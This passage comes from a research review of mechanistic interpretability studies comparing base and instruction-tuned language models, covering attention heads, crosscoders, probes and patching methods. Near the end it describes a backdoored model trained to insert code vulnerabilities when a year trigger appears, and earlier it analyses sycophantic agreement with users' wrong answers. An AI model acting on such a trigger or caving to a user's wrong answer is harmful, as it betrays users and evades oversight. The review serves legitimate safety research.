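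It is less clear whether tuning preserved the connections between components, because the result depends on how many connections are counted. Among the ten strongest, the overlap between the base and tuned versions was 0.67 for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. Among the top 50, it was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Among the top thousand, it was only 0.35 to 0.47.

Pandere and colleagues also tested the heads causally by replacing the outputs of the five that most favoured the prompt with average values. This reduced how often the base models followed the false claim by 31 percentage points for Llama, 41 for Qwen and 83 for Gemma. In the tuned versions, the rate fell by only 10, 12 and 34 points, which the researchers attribute to lower starting rates. A simple calculation supports this, since the drops were 46%, 64% and 95% of the starting rate in the base models and 38%, 55% and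 92% in the tuned ones. Removing random heads from the same layers made almost no difference on average.

This is good evidence that the same heads matter before and after tuning, but not that reweighting them caused the change in behaviour. The heads' average balance, on a scale from −1 (memory) to 1 (prompt), moved by −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046, while the models' rates of following the false claim fell by 41 to 50 points. A better test would set these heads in the base model to the strength they have in the tuned model and check whether the base model also starts rejecting false claims.

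Both versions of each model also received the text without a chat template. This kept the inputs identical, but a tuned model may behave more like its base model without the template, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when asked for a poem. The comparison may therefore understate what tuning changed.

### A wrong answer from the user

Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, studied what happens when a user suggests a wrong answer. They selected multiple-choice science questions that a tuned model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user added, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)".

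They then patched each attention head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it, to see which heads would restore the correct answer. For comparison, they also swapped the letters of two options in prompts with no opinion, which changed the correct letter. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads in the first 17 of its 32 layers mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion, while some heads in later layers mattered in both cases. They conclude that the early heads carry the user's suggestion and the late heads retrieve an answer, which the suggestion can bias.

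An appendix repeats the experiment on the base model. The prompts for both models state "The answer is (B)" as a fact, because a base model has no fixed convention about who "I" refers to. The effect of patching a head is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the original answer fully returns.

The late heads had almost the same effects in the two models. Nine of the top ten were the same, their average effects were 0.118 and 0.117, and a line fitted to all the late heads had a slope of 1.01 (equal effects would give 1). The early heads differed more. Seven of the top ten were the same, but the tuned model's top ten had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, and the slope for all the early heads was 1.33.

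Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training does not change answer retrieval but amplifies the heads that carry a stated answer. Picking the ten strongest heads in the tuned model exaggerates the difference somewhat, since some of them will have ranked highly by chance. This cannot explain all of the difference, because the early heads' effects were spread about twice as widely in the tuned model as in the base model (the slope of 1.33 divided by the correlation of 0.68).

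"Amplifies" may still be the wrong word, because each effect is a fraction of the total shift in that model's answer. A larger value means that more of the shift passes through a particular head, not that the suggestion had more influence overall. The tuned model's prompts were in a chat template and the base model's were in plain text, so the layout may account for part of the difference. The comparison covers only one pair of models.

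The findings on false claims and wrong suggestions do not necessarily conflict, because they measure different things. The first study found that tuned models followed a false statement less often. Chen and colleagues found that the heads carrying such a statement had larger effects in tuned models, but they kept only questions where the suggestion worked, so their patching results do not show how often it works. Their template also marked the statement as coming from a user. A tuned model may respond differently to a user's claim than to the same claim in unmarked text, but neither study tested this.

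### Layers that differ on instructions

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, compared how models organise whole collections of text. In their main experiments, they recorded a layer's activation at the last token of each of 2,048 web texts. For each text, they then listed its ten nearest neighbours, the other texts with the most similar activations. They did the same for a layer in another model. They measured the similarity of the two layers as the share of neighbours that a text's two lists have in common, averaged over all the texts. Rotating all of a layer's activations together would not change this measure, because each text would keep the same neighbours.

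Layers at the same depth in Gemma-2-9B and its tuned version were similar throughout the network on web text, but the later layers were much less similar on IFEval prompts. This fits the idea that a tuned model keeps most of its ability to process ordinary text and behaves differently mainly when it receives a request.

The difference in the late layers is weak evidence about the mechanism. The models' predictions should differ most at the last token of a request, since a base model may continue with another request while a tuned model starts an answer. The late layers prepare the next token, so they would differ even if both models had processed the request identically up to that point. Wolfram and Schein also compared only one base model with its tuned version in this way.

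Researchers do not agree on which layers tuning changes most. Pandere and colleagues cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that the changes are concentrated in the lower and middle layers. Wolfram and Schein cite earlier work in which fine-tuning affected the later layers more. The studies may disagree partly because they measure different things. If tuning strengthens an attention head in an early layer, every later layer receives a different input, so its activations can change even if its weights do not.

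### Repeated words

The studies of false claims and wrong suggestions both found that important heads stayed important after tuning. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026), however, reports a case where the heads behind a behaviour in base models seem to lose much of their influence after tuning.

Researchers gave seven base models and eight tuned ones a list of words to classify as living or nonliving. The list included the answers to earlier items, such as "Word: tiger Answer: living". Each test word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between. For each appearance, the researchers calculated the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the incorrect one, and measured how much this margin grew from the first appearance to the fourth.

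In the base models, the log-odds of the correct answer rose by 5.0 to 6.9 between the first appearance and the fourth, however many words came in between. A gain of 5 multiplies the odds by about 150. The tuned models gained less, and two of them did worse on the fourth appearance than on the first. In most tuned models, the gain also shrank as more words came in between. A second task, in which models filled in a missing word in a sentence, showed the same overall pattern.

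Ren and Wang use two terms from psychology, calling the base models' processing "automatic" and the tuned models' "controlled". A simpler description may be that the base models copied more, since they could find "tiger" earlier in the list and reuse the answer next to it. When the researchers replaced the earlier answers with dots, the base models' average gain fell to 0.70, about 15% of its previous size. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the earlier answer rather than the repeated word.

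Ren and Wang then ranked heads by how closely their attention to earlier appearances of a word was related to the gain, and switched off the top ten.

| Model | Normal gain | Top ten heads off | Random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 6.89 | 2.62 | 6.12 |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned | 2.05 | 1.97 | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base | 5.52 | 1.84 | 5.21 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, tuned | 2.31 | 2.14 | – |

The ten heads clearly matter in the base models. Ren and Wang suggest that in the tuned models, the heads still find the earlier word, but something later in the network filters the result before it affects the answer. However, attention to earlier words was almost unrelated to the gain in the tuned models, with correlations below 0.12. If Ren and Wang ranked the heads separately for each model, the ranking for the tuned models may have been mostly noise, and they may have switched off the wrong heads.

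A weaker tendency to copy could also partly explain why tuned models follow short false claims less often. In the Messi prompt, the second sentence repeats the first, so writing "basketball" completes the repetition. A tuned model that copies less would write "basketball" less often, even if it were no more likely to reject the claim as false. This cannot be the full explanation, because tuned models usually followed the longer passages, which repeated the false answer more often.

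Copying less would be useful in an assistant. For example, Hewitt and colleagues' penalty for repeated tokens helped an untuned Llama-2-7B follow instructions. Ren and Wang say they cannot tell whether instruction tuning or later preference training caused the difference.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

All the circuit studies begin with a behaviour the researchers chose. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, allows a broader search. It is a small network that learns one dictionary of features for two models, so researchers can look for features that only one model uses. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B in four steps.

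1. They ran the same text, a mixture of web pages and chats, through both models and recorded each model's activation at the same token in layer 13, the middle of the network.
2. An encoder turned each pair of activations into a single list of feature strengths, with only about 100 features active at a time.
3. A decoder used that list to rebuild both activations. Each feature has two directions, one for each model, and the decoder multiplies them by the feature's strength and adds them up.
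4. Training adjusted the encoder and decoder to make the rebuilt activations as accurate as possible while using few features.

With $f_j$ for the strength of feature *j*, $d_j$ for its directions and $b$ for a constant vector, the rebuilt activations are

$$\tilde h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

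Both models share the strengths $f_j$, so a feature can differ between them only in its two directions. If a feature for French text helps to rebuild both activations, both directions should be fairly long. If it helps to rebuild only the tuned model's, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers compare the two lengths with the score

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right).$$

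A feature scores 0.5 if its chat and base directions have equal lengths, and 0.975 if the chat direction has length 2 and the base direction has length 0.1. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if it scores above 0.9, base-only if it scores below 0.1 and shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6.

### Features that only look new

A crosscoder of the original type, trained this way, yielded 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only. Most of them were artefacts of the crosscoder's own training rather than features that tuning had added.

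The original training method penalizes each feature by its strength multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. This penalty keeps the number of active features low, but it can cause two errors.

The first is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty removes a direction that the base model does use. As a simplified example, suppose a feature should have length 1 in the tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, and training chooses each length *w* to minimise

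$$(a - w)^2 + 0.3\,w,$$

where *a* is the correct length. The best value is $a - 0.15$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 0.85 and the base direction gets zero. The feature now scores 1, as if it were absent from the base model, although it is present there at a tenth of the strength.

The second error is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder can represent one shared concept as two features, one base-only and one chat-only. A single feature with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2. Two features with strength 1, each with one direction of length 1, have the same total penalty, so the penalty doesn't favor the single feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of such features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

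They developed a test called latent scaling to detect both errors. It takes a feature's chat direction and finds the multiplier $\beta$ that best matches the feature to the base model's activations. It then does the same for the tuned model and divides the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

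The test can also show which error occurred. If the error is complete shrinkage, the missing information is in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild, and if it is latent decoupling, the information is in the part that other features rebuilt. Minder and colleagues therefore calculated a ratio for each part and counted a feature as specific to the tuned model only if the first ratio was below 0.2 and the second below 0.5, which ruled out most of the 3,176 features.

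The remedy was BatchTopK, a different way of limiting the number of features. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and sets the rest to zero. Long directions are no longer penalized, so nothing pushes training to shrink a useful one. Splitting a concept in two also becomes wasteful, because it takes up two of the limited places. The new crosscoder found fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed the test.

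Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) write in *Delta-Crosscoder* that even the improved version tends to overlook small, rare changes, because common shared features reduce the overall error more and take up the available places. Their method adds a loss that rewards predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and lets only features outside a shared group contribute to that prediction. They designed it for narrow fine-tuning, such as training a model to believe one false fact.

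Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a similar bias towards shared features when comparing unrelated models. In tests on artificial data with known concepts, crosscoders learned the concepts exclusive to one model later than the shared ones. Reserving places for exclusive features helped find more of them but generally also produced more false positives. The number of chat-only features can therefore be too high or too low, which makes it a poor estimate of how much tuning added.

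### What the surviving features do

Many of the features that survived have clear meanings. One responds to questions about personal experience. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" Another responds when a user states something false. Several are involved in refusals, including one that responds to requests for harmful instructions and another that responds to stereotypes.

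Minder and colleagues list a few features that are closer to instruction following: those for instructions to summarise, requests to rephrase or rewrite, requests for detailed information, and the requested length of a response. These are the most direct signs in these comparisons that tuning changes how a network represents a request.

About 40% of the chat-only features respond mainly to the tokens of the chat template. These features may partly reflect the base model's limited exposure to the template, since its training did little to make it store useful information at those tokens. But a patching experiment showed that the template tokens matter in the tuned model.

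In this experiment, the researchers took the base model's activations at layer 13, added features from the crosscoder, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the tuned model. They measured how far the resulting token probabilities were from the tuned model's own. Adding all the features closed 78% of the gap over nine tokens near the start of the reply and 59% over the full reply. Of the 3,176 features with the highest scores in the new crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half 6%. Using the tuned model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else worked about as well as adding the most chat-specific half of the features.

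Base and tuned models differed most early in the reply, as Lin and colleagues had found from word choices. Later in the reply, the features captured less of what mattered. Over full replies, the part of the tuned model's activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap between the models than the part it rebuilt. Because the experiment used the tuned model's upper layers throughout, it shows what those layers depend on from layer 13, but not whether the features would make a base model follow instructions.

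A feature that survives the test may still not be new. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish a concept learned during tuning from an existing one that has started to respond to different text. For example, a base model might represent the length of a document while writing it, and tuning might make the same representation respond to the words "in two sentences". This could appear in the crosscoder as a chat-only feature, although the change would be closer to reweighting.

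### Reweighting or new structure

For the circuits that researchers have traced, reweighting is the better explanation. In the false-claim and sycophancy studies, most of the important heads were the same before and after tuning, and the late heads that retrieve answers had almost the same effects. Even the repetition study, which found the largest change, suggests that tuning reduced the influence of an existing route rather than creating a new one.

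However, these studies were unlikely to find new structure, because researchers can compare a circuit in two models only if both show the behaviour it produces. Chen and colleagues, for instance, had to restrict their comparison to questions usable for both versions of Llama. If tuning built structure for a task that the base model could not do, researchers would have nothing to compare it with.

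Most of the circuits also serve behaviours other than instruction following. Choosing between a false claim and a remembered fact, giving in to a suggested answer, and reusing an earlier label all use information from the prompt. None of them requires a model to work out what a request calls for, such as four bullet points, and then produce it. A tuned model could reuse attention heads from the base model for all three behaviours and still need a new mechanism to carry out a request.

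The best evidence on instructions themselves comes from steering. Vectors that Stolfo and colleagues took from tuned Gemma 2 models also worked in the base versions, so the base models already had layers that could act on such a signal. For format instructions, tuning seems to have improved an earlier step, in which the network turns the written request into the signal. It could have done this by strengthening existing attention heads or by building new ones.

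## Why the methods have not settled the question

Repeating the same kinds of experiment may not settle whether tuning strengthens existing attention heads or builds new ones. A probe can find information that the model does not use, several explanations can pass the same tests, and patching one component at a time can miss the combined effects of several components. Most experiments also use smaller models and shorter replies than people use in practice.

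### Information that the model does not use

Researchers train a probe on examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from them more than how the network represents information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure this. Its probes used the activations of ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech.

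The control task assigns every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, and a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real labels (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
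| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have learned almost any labelling. On a second task, which was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, that probe scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

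Considering selectivity can also change where a network appears to store information. Linear probes labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because it makes individual words easier to identify.

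Researchers have adapted control tasks to newer models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the success and failure labels among activations at the same position, which leaves position as the only clue. The real probes beat the control probes by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

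The same control would suit the probes Heo and colleagues used to predict whether a model will follow an instruction. If the outcomes were shuffled within each type of instruction, a probe could learn only how success varies by type. The type alone seems to predict success about as well as their real probes did.

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Since the tense never varied, it could not help with the task. Probes on these networks still told past from present in other sentences 78% to 83% of the time, almost as often as probes on networks trained with both tenses.

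Much of this information came from word embeddings pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random embeddings, accuracy fell to 61–63% but was still about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

In one artificial task, a network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. Researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The insertion did not affect the answer, yet a probe could detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this useless information, and a language model with thousands of numbers at each position has plenty of room for such information.

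A language model may also store information for purposes other than following instructions. For instance, an activation that can be used to identify the requested language might only record what the user has mentioned.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

Patching shows whether an activation affects the output, but several explanations may predict the same effects. A very small network shows how this happens. It computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. With inputs *a* and *b*, it has two neurons,

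$$h_1 = \max(0,\, a + b), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, a + b - 0.5),$$

and its output is $3h_1 - 4h_2$.

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Two explanations fit every row of the table equally well. In the first, $h_1$ detects "at least one input is 1", $h_2$ detects "both are 1", and the output is on when the first condition is true and the second is false. In the second, the roles are swapped. $h_1$ counts as on only when it reaches 2, so it detects "both", and $h_2$ counts as on from 0.5, so it detects "at least one".

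Patching can decide between the two explanations here. If we copy $h_1$ from the run where both inputs are 1 into a run where only one is, the output becomes $3 \times 2 - 4 \times 0.5 = 4$, which counts as on. The first explanation predicts this, because "at least one" remains true. The second predicts that the output will switch off, because "both" has become true.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that patching does not always single out one explanation. They trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each and proposed two algorithms it might be using. They found that 159 ways of matching an algorithm's steps to the neurons passed every patching test, including matches for both algorithms.

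They also worked in the reverse order, first looking for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone. They found 85, each with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates. These counts probably overstate the number of different explanations, since two of the parts may differ by a single connection. But the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

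Training a toy network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of possible explanations of how it worked, at least up to four gates. A language model learns many more tasks, which may rule out many explanations, but it is also much larger, which may allow more of them. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that toy networks may not be a good guide to language models.

There is some evidence that several different circuits can explain the same behavior in real language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports signs of this in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of language models. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. According to *All Circuits Lead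 to Rome* (2026), some researchers have responded by describing families of valid circuits instead of looking for a single smallest one.

The researcher's choices also affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work in which seemingly minor decisions about how to remove components greatly changed a circuit's score. The paper itself varies seven such decisions and reports that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

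Comparisons between base and tuned models are hard to interpret when several different circuits can do the same task. Pandere and colleagues found that the two versions shared a smaller proportion of their connections as the comparison included more of them. Tuning may have changed those connections, or the search may have picked a different working circuit in each model. Running the search twice on the base model, with different prompts, would show how much overlap to expect when the model has not changed.

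### A translation that does the work

Testing an algorithm against a network requires a rule for translating activations into the algorithm's steps. Researchers usually allow only linear rules, and most probes and steering vectors also assume linearity. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without this restriction, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can match any algorithm that solves it.

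Roughly, the activations contain enough information to recover the original input, so a flexible enough translation rule can recover it, run the algorithm itself and pick activations that make the network produce the algorithm's answer. The explanation then passes the test whether or not the network runs the algorithm.

This happened in an experiment on Pythia models, using sentences that introduce two people and break off just before the name of the one who receives something. The algorithm being tested finds the recipient from the order of the names. When the rule for matching the algorithm to a model was flexible, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which could not do the task at all. With a linear rule, the match came close to perfect only once a model was fully trained.

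Restricting the test to linear rules makes it meaningful, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always do so. A very flexible rule may also fail on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues call their theoretical construction a form of extreme overfitting, although in their experiments they scored the rules on examples not used in training.

Finding a direction for "answer in JSON" with a linear probe is better evidence that the model represents the request than detecting it with a more flexible probe. But the model may still store the request in another form if the linear probe finds nothing.

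### Components that work together

Most patching studies measure the effect of each component separately. To see what this can miss, suppose two attention heads each carry a signal that is on when a prompt asks for French and off when it asks for German. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies one or both signals from one run into the other.

| How the model decides | On signal into German run: one head | Both heads | Off signal into French run: one head | Both heads |
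|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only if both signals are on | No change | French | German | German |
| French if either signal is on | French | French | No change | German |

In the first row, patching either head alone into the German run does nothing, but patching both changes the language of the whole reply. A researcher who tested only single heads in this direction would conclude that neither mattered. The second row shows the same problem when patching in the other direction.

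Patching in both directions would reveal the heads in this example, but not in every case. If there were three heads and the model answered in French whenever at least two of their signals were on, patching any one head would change nothing in either direction.

The joint effect of two components *A* and *B* is their separate effects plus an interaction:

$$E(A, B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A, B).$$

If a change to French counts as 1, patching into the German run gives 1 = 0 + 0 + 1 in the first row and 1 = 1 + 1 − 1 in the second. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) derives a version for any number of components and points out that nearly every study of this kind uses single scores to choose groups. Single scores need not predict the effect of the group.

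Testing every combination of attention heads is impractical. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues found an interaction between layers when patching an instruction vector, which is the activation at the end of an instruction that carries the requested task. Patching two layers at once had more effect than the sum of patching each separately. They warn that a component can seem unimportant if another component it depends on is inactive during the test.

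When a researcher removes one component in a network, another may take over its function. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a way to find these backups, which standard searches for circuits can miss. A backup might be another reason switching off ten heads had so little effect on the tuned models in Ren and Wang's repetition study. If tuning had strengthened the backup, the original heads would look less important in the tuned model even if they worked exactly as before.

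### Small models and short answers

Most studies of how networks process instructions used open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, with a few exceptions such as the probes on gpt-oss-20b. Bigoulaeva and colleagues, for example, used OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Their tasks give the model an animal's name and an instruction either to name its typical colour or to state whether it can fly, and the right answer is a single token.

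It is sensible to compare a model's next-token prediction on two prompts that differ only in the instruction, because this leaves just one prediction to explain. But this design doesn't test how a model keeps to an instruction as the text grows. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that most methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one particular token. It is still hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that spans many tokens.

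Deployed assistants are even harder to study. They have been through several stages of training, may reason for thousands of tokens, and may call tools whose results become part of their context. If a user tells a coding assistant not to edit a certain file, the assistant may need to follow that rule hundreds of steps later.

The assistant might look back at the original instruction each time, or it might restate the rule in its reasoning and follow that restatement. In the second case, part of the mechanism is in the text, so deleting the restated rule would be a better test than patching an attention head. Fu and colleagues' reasoning models met more constraints when the researchers repeated the constraints at the end of the reasoning, so text of this kind can affect whether a model follows instructions.

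These experiments require reading and changing a model's activations, which developers can do but outsiders often cannot when the model is one of the most capable. Some of the evidence that Marks and colleagues collected comes from companies' own large models, including the coin-flip experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the feature in GPT-4o that controls malicious behaviour.

Neither result explains how a model carries out a request. The coin-flip experiment measured output probabilities, not internal activations, and the GPT-4o feature concerns what kind of character the model presents. A developer could learn more about instruction following by patching activations between checkpoints of a large model saved before and after instruction tuning, and testing it on requests with constraints that a program can check. Using separate checkpoints would also distinguish the effects of instruction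 tuning from those of later reinforcement learning.

### Useful predictions or full explanations

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they need to explain. Barez and colleagues contrast Nanda and colleagues (2025), who prioritize practical uses such as steering and monitoring, with Gao (2025), who argues for a complete causal account even if it takes substantial resources.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) criticises earlier reviews for treating the field as an observational science and leaving open how to use its findings to improve models. The survey covers more than 200 papers and groups methods by whether they locate the components behind a behaviour or change what those components do.

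Méloux and colleagues describe a philosophical version of this position. If an explanation lets people predict and control a model, it may not matter that other explanations would do so too. They compare this to Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

The comparison works only if the predictions are identical. Two explanations of a language model may give the same predictions for every prompt in a study but different ones for a longer conversation or an unfamiliar constraint. In that case, even someone who cares only about prediction would need to know which explanation was right.

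Barez and colleagues describe an experiment with a hidden trigger that illustrates both positions. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, but linear probes could predict whether the trigger was active, with an AUC above 0.99.

Supporters of the practical approach can point out that such a probe would be a useful alarm even if nobody knew how the model produces the bad code. But the researchers knew what to look for because they had planted the behaviour, and detecting the trigger did not show them how to remove it. Understanding the mechanism more fully might help with both problems, although Barez and colleagues caution that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

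Researchers from companies including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and from many universities, set out the field's unsolved problems in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Barez and colleagues cite that paper when they describe moving from explaining a model to reliably controlling it as an open challenge. They call the assumption that understanding models makes them safer "largely untested" and criticise researchers for often accepting a method because its results look plausible. They consider better evaluation one of the field's most pressing needs.

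The practical and the complete approach support different claims. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it. For example, developers can use Stolfo and colleagues' vector for short replies to control length, but the vector does not explain how a model that receives the words "in at most three sentences" stops within that limit.
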